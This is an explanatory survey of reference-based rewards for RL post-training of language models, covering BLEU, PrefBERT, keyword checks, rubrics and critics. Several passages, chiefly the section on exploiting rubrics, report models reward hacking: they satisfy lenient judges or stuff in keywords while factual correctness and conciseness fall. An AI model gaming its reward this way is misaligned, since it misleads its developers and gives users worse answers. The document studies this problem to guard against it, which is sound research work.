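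Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the study compared these figures with scores for responses to unrelated prompts, which are only 0.1 to 0.2. Answers to the same prompt that express different ideas typically score about 0.7. An effect remained against this fairer baseline, with pairs in the original study scoring above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. They also noted that the study had no human answers for comparison. They tried to collect some, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. Azad and Baten compared models with people on other tasks, and their results support the view that models are less varied.

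Training can preserve more of this variety. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) used Reddit prompts that each had several human stories. They multiplied the DPO loss for each pair of stories by a weight that increases with how much the better story differs from the others written for that prompt.

For each prompt, the smallest weight is 0 and the weights add up to the number of responses. If a prompt has two equally typical poems about trains and one about a bedroom, the weights are 0, 0 and 3, so the model learns nothing from pairs where a train poem is the better one. This may explain why quality fell when the researchers allowed at most four responses per prompt. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 fixed the problem but reduced variety somewhat.

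With the full dataset, their best 8-billion-parameter model produced stories almost as varied as the human ones. Its quality score, from a reward model trained to predict Reddit upvotes, was close to GPT-4o's. The same reward model scored the human stories below those of GPT-4o and other leading models, even though it was trained on votes for human writing. Either the models' stories were better by Reddit's standards or the reward model gave too much weight to their polish.

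The team also compared sets of four stories by hand. Percentages don't add up to 100 where evaluators couldn't decide.

| Which set... | New method vs GPT-4o | New method vs ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| has the best story? | 68% to 24% | 50% to 34% |
| is more varied? | 100% to 0% | 62% to 26% |

The quality result against ordinary DPO was not statistically significant. Five of the paper's authors did the evaluation. They didn't know which model had written which set, and they read summaries instead of full stories. The first question also favours more varied sets, because they are more likely to contain one outstanding story even if their average quality is no better.

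The method may not make every aspect of a story more varied. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that models trained with diversity-preserving methods still converge on the same emotional arcs and types of opening. Measures based on wording or overall similarity, like those Chung and colleagues used, can miss this.

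## Rewarding word and meaning overlap with the reference

The simplest way to use a reference answer in reinforcement learning is to reward each rollout for resembling it. A program can measure the resemblance, so the developer needs no preference data or reward model. Although BLEU had performed poorly on dialogue, two overlapping teams at the University of Maryland tried it on modern models in 2025. One found that it worked about as well as a reward model, while the other found that it lowered GPT-4's ratings of the models' answers.

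### How BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore work

BLEU counts shared n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. The precision $p_n$ is the share of an answer's n-grams that also appear in the reference. This measure can favor an answer with the wrong meaning, as an example in *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) shows. When the reference is "people like foreign cars", the answer "people like visiting places abroad" shares the consecutive words "people like", while "consumers prefer imported cars" shares only "cars", even though it means nearly the same thing as the reference.

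| Answer | Words in the reference | Word pairs in the reference | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| consumers prefer imported cars | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| people like visiting places abroad | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.32 |

BLEU-2 is the geometric mean of the two precisions, so the poor answer scores $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.25} \approx 0.32$. The general formula is

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

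where $c$ is the length of the answer and $r$ the length of the reference. Usually $N$ is 4 and the weights $w_n$ are equal. Neither answer above shares three consecutive words with the reference, so both would score zero on the full measure. Implementations often add a small smoothing term to avoid this.

Two rules prevent easy cheating. Each n-gram in the reference can match only as many times as it occurs there, so "cars cars cars cars" gets credit for one word in four. The brevity penalty, BP, lowers the scores of very short answers. The single word "cars" has perfect word precision, but the penalty multiplies its score by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05.

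With several references, an n-gram counts as a match if it appears in any of them, and $r$ is the length of the reference closest in length to the answer. If we add "shoppers prefer imported cars" as a second reference, the good answer matches on three of its four words and two of its three word pairs. Its BLEU-2 rises from 0 to 0.71, while the poor answer's stays at 0.32.

ROUGE, a family of metrics from summarisation, mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the answer. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. That sequence covers one of the reference's four words for the good answer and two for the poor one, so ROUGE-L also ranks the poor answer higher.

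BERTScore compares meanings. A language model called BERT turns each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding words, and the cosine similarity between two vectors indicates how close their meanings are. With reference tokens $z_i$ and answer tokens $y_j$, all scaled to length 1, recall and precision are

$$R = \frac{1}{|z|} \sum_{i} \max_{j} z_i^\top y_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{j} \max_{i} z_i^\top y_j$$

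and the final score is $2PR/(P+R)$. Each token pairs with its closest counterpart in the other text, so "imported" can get credit for matching "foreign". This handles paraphrases, but a good answer that takes a different approach from the reference still has little to match.

### Why earlier attempts failed

Translation researchers were already optimising BLEU in the 2000s. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that this work repeatedly led to unstable training and worse text.

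The instability comes partly from how little information the reward gives. The model writes a whole sentence and receives one number, which doesn't show which words affected it. Updates based on a few samples can therefore point in very different directions from one batch to the next. The problem is worse for a weak model, because few of its outputs share any long phrases with the reference.

Rewarding overlap with the reference can make text worse, and the clearest example comes from summarisation. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) compared models trained on news articles and had five crowd workers rate each of 100 summaries per model. The model trained only to maximise ROUGE had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the least readable summaries. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reports a similar trade-off,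 with higher ROUGE scores but lower scores on measures based on question answering. It suggests the model may lose some of what it learned about language from ordinary likelihood training.

Training on both ROUGE and likelihood fixed the problem in the 2017 experiments. The combined model produced the most readable and relevant summaries, and its ROUGE score was still higher than with likelihood alone. In current methods, the KL penalty has a similar effect.

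### Comparing BLEU with human votes

Before training any models, Chang and colleagues tested how often BLEU agrees with people. They took about 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with two chatbot replies and a user's vote for one of them. The dataset has no reference answers, so they had leading models write some. They then checked how often the reply the user chose had the higher BLEU score.

| Measure | Agreement with votes |
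|---|---|
| Longer reply wins | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, which would put it below the smaller one. The discrepancy hardly matters, because a sample this size has a margin of error of about 3 points. BLEU is clearly better than choosing the longer reply and at most slightly worse than the reward models. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score gave higher agreement than either alone, so each measures something the other doesn't.

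BLEU can reward a reply for following instructions and getting facts right, even though it checks neither directly, because such a reply tends to share these details with a good reference. In one example, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, with one answer in Ukrainian and one in English. The preferred reply gained BLEU points for its two language headings and the figure 6.1 billion, all of which were in the reference.

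The quality of the references matters more than how many there are. References from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, gave only 60.9% agreement, which is worse than choosing the longer reply.

Agreement also tended to be lower when the references and replies differed more in length, with a correlation of −0.78 across reference writers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest models, but its references were about 4.5 times as long as the replies, and agreement was 69.5%. Claude's references were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues suspect that longer texts contain more unmatched phrases, which obscure the useful signal.

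The brevity penalty may also contribute. Suppose one reply has 100 words and the other 120. With a 160-word reference, the penalty favours the longer reply by a factor of 1.3. With a 450-word reference, the factor is 2.1, which can easily outweigh a difference in content and make BLEU behave more like a rule for picking the longer reply.

### Why BLEU did better on writing than on mathematics

Chang and colleagues also sorted 18,219 votes into six domains, using one Claude reference per prompt. BLEU compared best with the reward models on writing and code, and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. This is close to the opposite of what we would expect if references were most useful when there is one right answer.

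Of the measures compared, BLEU came closest to the reward models' accuracy on writing and code, where accuracy means agreement with human votes. The paper describes this as BLEU aligning best with reward models in those domains, which could be misread as meaning that the two choose the same replies.

The mathematics result says more about BLEU than about references. Take the reference "17 times 24 is 408" and two replies:

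| Reply | Word precision | Pair precision | Brevity penalty | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 times 24 is 418 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.77 |
| The answer is 408 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0.78 | 0.32 |

The wrong reply scores more than twice as high as the right one, because BLEU gives the decisive number no more weight than any other word. A program that compares the last number in each reply with the same reference would grade both replies correctly. Equivalent equations can also be written quite differently, and BLEU may split equations into words badly.

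For the writing category, the result is evidence that one good reference helps a program predict which reply users will prefer. It's much weaker evidence about literary quality, because the category includes role-playing, summarisation and editing as well as requests to write something. Many of the votes also probably depended on whether a reply followed the instructions, had a suitable format and was long enough, which BLEU can detect more easily than whether a poem is moving.

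Matching a reward model's accuracy also means little if the reward model can't judge literary quality either. *Beyond Correctness* tests this with 1,800 human-ranked pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, matched for correctness, factual accuracy and length. Standard reward models chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing reached 81.8%, although reasoning lowered accuracy on LitBench's Reddit stories.

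Standard reward models therefore seem to get much of their accuracy on ordinary prompts from differences in qualities that this benchmark holds equal, and BLEU probably does too. There is little reason, then, to trust either to choose between two competent poems about leaving home.

### Training models on BLEU

The BLEUBERI method uses BLEU as the reward in GRPO. Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 training data, most of them related to writing. Each prompt already had a reference answer, and people wrote 45.2% of these answers. The researchers had the model answer every prompt before training and kept the 5,000 prompts where its answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then trained the model with GRPO for one pass through these prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt.

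They compared this with SFT on the same references and with GRPO using the smaller reward model. The table shows average scores across MT-Bench, two versions of Arena-Hard and WildBench, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. The Llama model got a round of SFT first because it could barely handle chat prompts.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the methods below | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
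| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own post-trained version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

BLEU comes close to the reward model on Qwen2.5-7B, and most of the gap is from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. BLEU is behind on all four benchmarks on the smaller Qwen model, but slightly ahead on Llama.

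The comparison with SFT is less favourable to BLEU. One pass of SFT involves far fewer updates than one pass of GRPO. When the researchers ran SFT for the same 1,250 steps, or about nine passes through the data, it beat BLEU on both Qwen models and tied on Llama. The methods are too different for an entirely fair comparison, but these averages give no clear reason to reward overlap with the references rather than run SFT on them for longer. A later comparison of reference-based rewards was also less favourable to BLEU.

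The results of BLEU training depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 after training on the 1,000 hardest prompts, 40.7 after training on 1,000 random ones, and 33.4 after training on the 1,000 easiest, which is slightly worse than with no training. "Hard" here means only that the model's answers looked unlike the reference, so some hard prompts may have had many good answers. Training with the reward model was less sensitive to the choice of prompts, at least on the Qwen models.

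**Choosing references.** The original Tülu 3 references gave the best result in the 1,000-prompt experiments, at 45.3. New references from o4-mini and Claude gave 42.9 and 42.4. Gemini's gave 34.6, almost no improvement, as we would expect from its long answers. Combining the Tülu 3 references with four model-written sets gave 44.2, slightly less than the Tülu 3 references alone. References whose BLEU scores agreed better with human votes tended to produce better models, but the correlation was only 0.34, and five reference writers are too few to establish a pattern.

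Collecting new references from four models for all 50,000 prompts cost about $352. Scoring an answer with BLEU is up to 48 times faster than scoring it with the smaller reward model.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.3 on WildBench's creative tasks before training. It scored 66.7 after training with BLEU as the reward, 67.2 with the reward model, and 60.4 after one pass of SFT. Chang and colleagues conclude that BLEU doesn't compromise creativity. These scores suggest that individual answers got better, but, like win rates, they don't measure repetition across answers.

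Training seems to make the openings of answers less varied. After BLEU training, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", compared with fewer than 1% of the references. After training with the reward model, it began 70.6% with "Sure!". Since BLEU hardly rewards "Certainly!", the researchers think GRPO amplified a slight tendency the model already had.

Training with BLEU also made Qwen2.5-7B's answers more factual on some tests. An automatic checker split each answer into separate claims and searched the web for support. On history questions, the BLEU-trained model scored 54.2, compared with 50.5 for the model trained with the reward model and 51.4 for the SFT model. It also scored highest on a test of long factual answers, and tied with the reward-model version on questions about current facts.

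Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained with BLEU and the other with the reward model. They didn't know which version had written which answer, and the researchers had removed openers such as "Certainly!". One co-author judged the BLEU version's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did in 52.5%.

Both figures count ties in BLEU's favour. The second reader preferred the reward model's answer in the other 47.5% of cases, so if that reader judged more than 5% of pairs to be ties, the reward model won more often than BLEU. The two readers also agreed only fairly well with each other. The evaluation makes it unlikely that BLEU training ruined the text, as ROUGE training did in 2017, but it can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

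### PrefBERT: learning to score against a reference

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed formula with PrefBERT, a trained model with 150 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the reward model used for comparison. PrefBERT reads a reference answer followed by a model's answer and outputs a number between 0 and 1.

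The training data consist of about 19,000 such pairs, each with a quality rating $s$ from 1 to 5 that the researchers describe as human. They converted each rating to $(s-1)/4$, so a 4 becomes 0.75, and trained PrefBERT to minimise the squared error of its predictions. PrefBERT can therefore learn which differences from a reference affect the rating. The input doesn't include the prompt, so PrefBERT has to infer from the reference what the user wanted.

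An earlier draft, Liang, Li and colleagues' *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, shows how the measures differ on a prompt that asks for 66 words supporting a petition to save the cancelled television series *The Exorcist*. Of the two replies, one treats the request as a misunderstanding and takes 688 words, while the other supports the petition in 58 words.

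| Measure | 688-word reply | 58-word reply |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 1 | 4 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Reward model | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| PrefBERT | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Liang and colleagues present this as evidence that ROUGE-L and BERTScore can't distinguish good replies from bad ones. But for GRPO, which reply scores higher matters more than the size of the gap, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. In a group containing just these two replies, ROUGE-L and PrefBERT would both give the good one an advantage of 1 and the bad one −1, while BERTScore and the reward model would do the reverse. A tiny gap is still risky because it may be mostly noise, which GRPO would scale up to the same advantages as a large gap.

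Li, Chang and colleagues used each measure as the GRPO reward for two small, already post-trained Qwen2.5 models. The prompts were questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model, and requests that a model had written to match web documents. GPT-4 rated the models' answers from 1 to 5. For the 3-billion-parameter model, four of the researchers also rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written each answer.

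| Reward or method (3B model) | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| SFT | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

GPT-4 gave almost equal ratings to the models trained with PrefBERT and with the reward model, but human raters strongly preferred the PrefBERT-trained model. Training with the reward model made answers very long, which apparently raised GPT-4's ratings but lowered the human ones. PrefBERT avoided this, perhaps because it compared every answer with a reference of ordinary length. Some of its gain may still come from presentation, since 81% of the PrefBERT-trained model's answers used markdown, up from 29% before training.

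Human raters gave PrefBERT an average of 3.55 when the three prompt sources are weighted equally, compared with 3.27 for the untrained model and 3.20 for ROUGE-L. This is a clear improvement if the per-source averages are correct. The paper also reports overall ratings of 3.36 for PrefBERT and 3.31 for ROUGE-L, a much smaller gap, but 3.36 can't be PrefBERT's overall average when its per-source averages range from 3.5 to 3.6.

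The overlap scores did worse here than in the BLEUBERI experiments. Training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore as the reward slightly lowered GPT-4's ratings of the 3B model. A 1.5B model's rating fell from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and 2.47 with BERTScore. In the BLEUBERI experiments, a model trained with BERTScore as the reward scored 44.2 on the benchmarks, about the same as with BLEU and 10 points higher than with no training.

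The references probably explain much of the difference. SFT on Li, Chang and colleagues' references made the 3B model far worse, which suggests that it could already write better answers than many of the references. Rewarding the model for resembling those references would also push it toward worse answers. Chang and colleagues started with models that had little or no post-training, which could not write answers as good as the references they were given.

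PrefBERT improved the models despite the weak references, perhaps because it predicts a quality rating rather than only measuring resemblance. The reference's contribution is unclear because PrefBERT and the reward model also differ in size and training data. A simple test would be to give PrefBERT references from unrelated prompts.

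## Breaking the reference into points that can be checked

BLEU and similar scores reward an answer for sharing words with the reference, whether or not those words matter. A developer can instead use the reference to work out what a good answer needs to contain, and reward only that. This leaves the rest of the answer freer to differ from the reference. A program can search the answer for required keywords, or a judge model can check it against a set of criteria.

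### Keywords and style checks

Jiang and colleagues use keywords in their method, reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR). Before training begins, GPT-4o-mini reads each prompt without the reference and lists the key points that an answer must address. It then reads the reference and picks out keywords of one or two words for each key point. Finally, it writes three to six short Python functions that test whether an answer resembles the reference in stylistic features such as length, number of paragraphs or use of bullet points. Each function has a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

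During training, a program searches each rollout for the keywords and lists the ones it finds in order, including repeats. It compares this list with the list from the reference, using the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is also the basis of ROUGE-L. With $K_z^m$ for the reference's keywords on key point $m$, $K_y^m$ for the rollout's, and $M$ key points in total, the content reward is

$$r_c = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\operatorname{len}\big(\operatorname{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\big)}{\max\big(\operatorname{len}(K_z^m), \operatorname{len}(K_y^m)\big)}$$

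Suppose a key point has the reference keywords A B C D, and a rollout contains A C B. The longest sequence that appears in both in the same order has two keywords, either A B or A C. Dividing by the length of the longer list, which is four, gives a score of 2/4. Counting shared keywords without regard to order would give 3/4. Repetition doesn't help, because a rollout that contains A B C D three times over scores 4/12.

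The style reward is the total weight of the functions that the rollout passes, and the final reward is the average of the content and style rewards. Each prompt has three references, and each key point takes its score from whichever reference matches best.

To check the extraction, the researchers scored every reference against its own keywords and functions, and dropped prompts where both rewards fell below 0.7. Preparing 10,000 prompts cost about $21. Computing the rewards added less than 1% to training time, compared with 8% for a reward model.

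### How keywords compare with other rewards

Jiang and colleagues trained models on the same 10,000 prompts with several rewards. The table shows average scores on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, and two tests of how well models follow explicit instructions, IFEval and FollowBench.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| SFT | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 |
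| GRPO with the reference's probability | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| GRPO with a rubric judge | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| GRPO with RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

SFT on ten times more data came close to RLVRR, scoring 30.5 and 38.5. BLEU did worse than SFT on the same prompts. One reason may be that Jiang and colleagues chose their prompts at random, whereas BLEUBERI trains on those with the lowest starting BLEU scores.

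Most of RLVRR's lead over the reward model comes from the two instruction-following tests. On the 3B model, it leads by 4.9 points on IFEval and 3.6 on FollowBench, but by only 1.3 on AlpacaEval and 1.6 on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers. Removing the style checks puts RLVRR behind the reward model on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard but barely changes its instruction-following scores, which seem to benefit from the keywords instead.

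That judge was GPT-4.1-mini and the references came from GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, so some of the gain may come from writing more like the judge. With references from Llama3-70B, RLVRR averaged 28.9, well above SFT on the same references (24.8) but level with the reward model, which needs no references.

Jiang and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time on the 3B model.

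| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 31.1 |
| One reference instead of three | 30.7 |
| Keywords picked directly, without key points | 30.2 |
| No style reward | 28.3 |
| Random words as keywords | 27.0 |
| No content reward | 18.1 |
| Share of keywords present, ignoring order | 17.8 |

The last version did worse than having no content reward. The model learned to write extremely long answers that included as many keywords as possible.

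More surprisingly, choosing 15% of the reference's words at random, after removing common ones such as "the", beat both BLEU and SFT. Identifying the words that matter instead of choosing random ones adds about four points, and much of the remaining benefit must come from the scoring formula and the style checks.

RLVRR combines easily with RLVR because a program computes the reward. Training on 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 open-ended prompts gave a mathematics average of 51.9, the same as training on 10,000 mathematics problems, and raised the open-ended average from 22.6 to 30.7.

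A keyword search doesn't check how an answer uses the words. For example, one AlpacaEval question asks whether Facebook changed its name. The false answer "Facebook never became Meta Platforms in 2021" would match the keywords "Meta Platforms" and "2021" just as well as the correct answer does.

### Turning a reference into a rubric

A judge model can check whether an answer makes the right claim, whatever its wording. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a strong model read each question and its reference answer and write a rubric. They asked for 7 to 20 criteria, each understandable on its own and labelled Essential (weight 1.0), Important (0.7), Optional (0.3) or Pitfall (0.9). The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. A pitfall counts as met if the answer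 avoids it.

With a single criterion, such as "the final answer is 408", this is the same as RLVR.

One of their medical examples is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 units but recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The table shows the rubric applied to two invented answers. One recommends 150 units and explains why, without showing any calculation. The other does the calculation and recommends all 780.

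| Criterion | Weight | 150 units | 780 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower safe dose | 0.7 | no | first half |
| Says the results show severe acidosis that needs caution | 0.3 | no | first half |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | no | yes |
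| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | yes | no |

The safe answer scores 2.6 out of 5.3, or 0.49. A strict judge gives the dangerous answer 1.7, or 0.32. But a judge that gives full credit for the two half-met criteria scores the dangerous answer 0.51, which is higher than the safe one.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which gave the best results overall. They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and tested it on 1,000 others.

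| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge with no reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge shown the reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric written from the reference | 35.9% |

Access to the reference improved the model-written rubrics by 3.9 points. The small lead over the doctors' rubrics is probably noise, since the paper elsewhere reports 37.2% for what appears to be the same setup as the 35.9% run. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. The researchers suspect that it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes another model will make.

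HealthBench is a favourable test for this method because it also scores answers against rubrics. The relative gain over a judge with no reference or rubric was up to 31% on HealthBench, but at most 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The experiments cover only medicine and science.

### Faulty rubrics

Criteria drawn from one reference can be too specific, and *Rubricon* (2026) reports this problem even with references written by experts. When a model compared answers with an expert's and turned the flaws it found into new criteria, those criteria tended to require the expert's particular details and choices.

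Criteria written by models also have more ordinary flaws. *C2* (2026) manually checked 80 rubrics written by Qwen3-8B and found that 33.8% were ambiguous and 26.3% had irrelevant criteria. Training the model to write more discriminating rubrics cut these figures to 5.0% and 12.5%, but the share that were too restrictive rose from 12.5% to 18.8%.

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) looks for unnecessary criteria by editing a good answer that fails a criterion until it passes, then asking a judge whether the answer has improved. In one example, the question asks which of four numbers is prime, and a proposed criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. Splitting a good one-step explanation in two doesn't improve it, so the method rejects the criterion. The reverse test, editing a two-step answer until it fails the criterion, is misleading here because the edit removes the whole explanation,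 which makes the answer worse and the criterion look useful.

### How models exploit rubrics

A model in training can learn to exploit weaknesses in a rubric or its judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics and used three leading models to recheck the training judge's decisions. It measured how often all three rejected criteria that the judge had only just begun to credit.

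With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, which Gunjal and colleagues also used, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error, at 33% of cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion, as in the bicarbonate example. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar error, in which judges give high scores for information that the answer doesn't contain.

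Even with a stronger judge, a model can satisfy a rubric and still write a worse answer. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three leading models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Judge models usually favour long answers, so bias is unlikely to explain their preference for the shorter originals.

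Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics reward adding material too heavily. Criteria that require an answer to contain something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts that should appear, but not every way in which an answer might mislead or ramble. HealthBench also puts most of its weight, 76.1%, on things to include. In the run with the stronger judge, the HealthBench score kept rising until the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model. The gains that Gunjal and colleagues report on HealthBench could therefore hide a similar decline.

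Writing more penalties is one possible remedy. *RubricHub* (2026), the source of the rubrics in these experiments, includes a prompt for generating 3 to 25 penalty criteria based on the reference. *ARES* (2026) requires both positive and negative criteria in every rubric.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always earns a reward. It scores all rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison within a GRPO group fair.

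They tested this on Qwen3-8B, using a stronger judge to track quality. Without dropout, scores from the stronger judge on hard HealthBench prompts peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while scores from the training judge climbed to 72%. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical prompts and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Peak scores hardly changed on the medical prompts and rose by about two points on the science questions, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would get most of the benefit without dropout.

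### Looking for the criterion an answer fails

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list of criteria with a critic, a second model trained to read each answer and name one thing that is probably wrong with it. One fault is enough to reject an answer that must meet every criterion. An outside validator checks the critic's claim. If the critic is right, it gets a reward of 1 and the writing model gets 0. If the critic is wrong, the rewards are reversed.

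For short biographies, the validator checked the suspected error against Wikipedia. When Qwen3-8B wrote eight sentences, 88.9% of the facts were correct after training, up from 65.3% before. A method that checks every fact reached 86.7%. The critic's method needed about 77,000 checks instead of 439,000.

For programming, the critic proposed a test that the code might fail. Models trained this way averaged 53.2 and 56.6 across several benchmarks, slightly above the 52.3 and 55.9 for models trained with a fixed set of tests, although they used only 9% as many problems.

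The critic has to keep learning. In a test with a smaller model, training with a frozen critic led to biographies that were 82.5% accurate, about the same as with a trained critic. But the model reached that accuracy partly by including fewer facts. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts, down from 19.6 before training, whereas those from the version with a trained critic averaged 21.6. A reliable validator matters even more, because when random verdicts replaced the validator's, accuracy fell slightly below that of the untrained model.

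This process doesn't use a reference answer. A developer could give the validator one as evidence, for example to check a claim that the answer omits an important fact. That would help only where the reference is enough to decide whether the claim is true.

### Choosing between two answers

Another approach changes the task so that it has a right answer. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) took about 20,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, from preference datasets. Their method, VMR-RLVR, shows the model both answers in random order. The model reasons about which is better and ends with "A" or "B", and a program checks the letter.

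The method needs an answer known to be worse, as well as the reference. A correct choice is also weak evidence of good reasoning, since a guess succeeds half the time.

Training only on these choices made the model's responses very short. Adding ordinary training with a reward model on 5% of a set of prompts, with a weight of 0.1, fixed this. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, including on two creative-writing benchmarks.

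| Training | Creative Writing v3 | Arena-Hard 2.0, creative | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 2.5 | 32.7 |
| DPO on the same pairs | 58.3 | 4.4 | 33.8 |
| Reward model, prompts from the pairs | 63.8 | 3.8 | 33.9 |
| Choices, plus 5% of those prompts | 68.5 | 3.5 | 35.6 |
| Reward model, general prompts | 69.5 | 4.8 | 37.5 |
| Choices, plus 5% of the general prompts | 75.7 | 6.2 | 40.8 |

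Learning to choose between answers seems to improve the model's own writing. The gain over a reward model averaged 2.3 points for a smaller reasoning model, but only 0.5 for a model that doesn't reason before answering. Zhang, Ding and colleagues conclude that the method depends on existing reasoning ability.

Another possible explanation is that the choice-based version had less opportunity to exploit the reward model, because it relied on it much less. Training with the reward model alone on the prompts from the pairs pushed several scores below those of the untrained model, which suggests that the model was exploiting the reward. A run with only the small reward-model component would help separate the two explanations.

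### What these methods lose on a poem

The reference poem about leaving home contains a kettle, a door, a train and a coat, in that order. If RLVRR took these as the keywords for one key point, the nonsense line "The kettle cooled. I shut the train and took my mother's door" would match kettle, train and door, and would score 2/4, as in the earlier A C B example. A good poem about an empty bedroom would score zero on keywords unless it shared words with one of the other two references, though the style checks could still reward it for having four short lines.

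Jiang and colleagues found that a model trained with RLVRR gave answers about as varied in wording as those of a model trained with a reward model. Their benchmarks contain little creative writing, though, so the finding may not hold for tasks such as writing a poem about trains, where different poems can use quite different words.

Rubric criteria for a poem can be too specific or too general. Requiring the poem to mention a coat would fail good poems that don't. Requiring a concrete detail would accept those poems, but a competent model will include one nearly every time, so the criterion will produce few differences in score for GRPO to learn from.

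Adding up separate criteria also misses how the parts of a poem work together. A bouncy limerick about a mother's farewell could pass both "has a regular rhythm" and "describes a painful parting", even though the rhythm spoils the sadness. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) makes the same argument about stories, where a character's psychology shapes the plot and the plot limits the tone. It reports that the team's earlier attempt to judge creative work with an elaborate tree of criteria failed for this reason.

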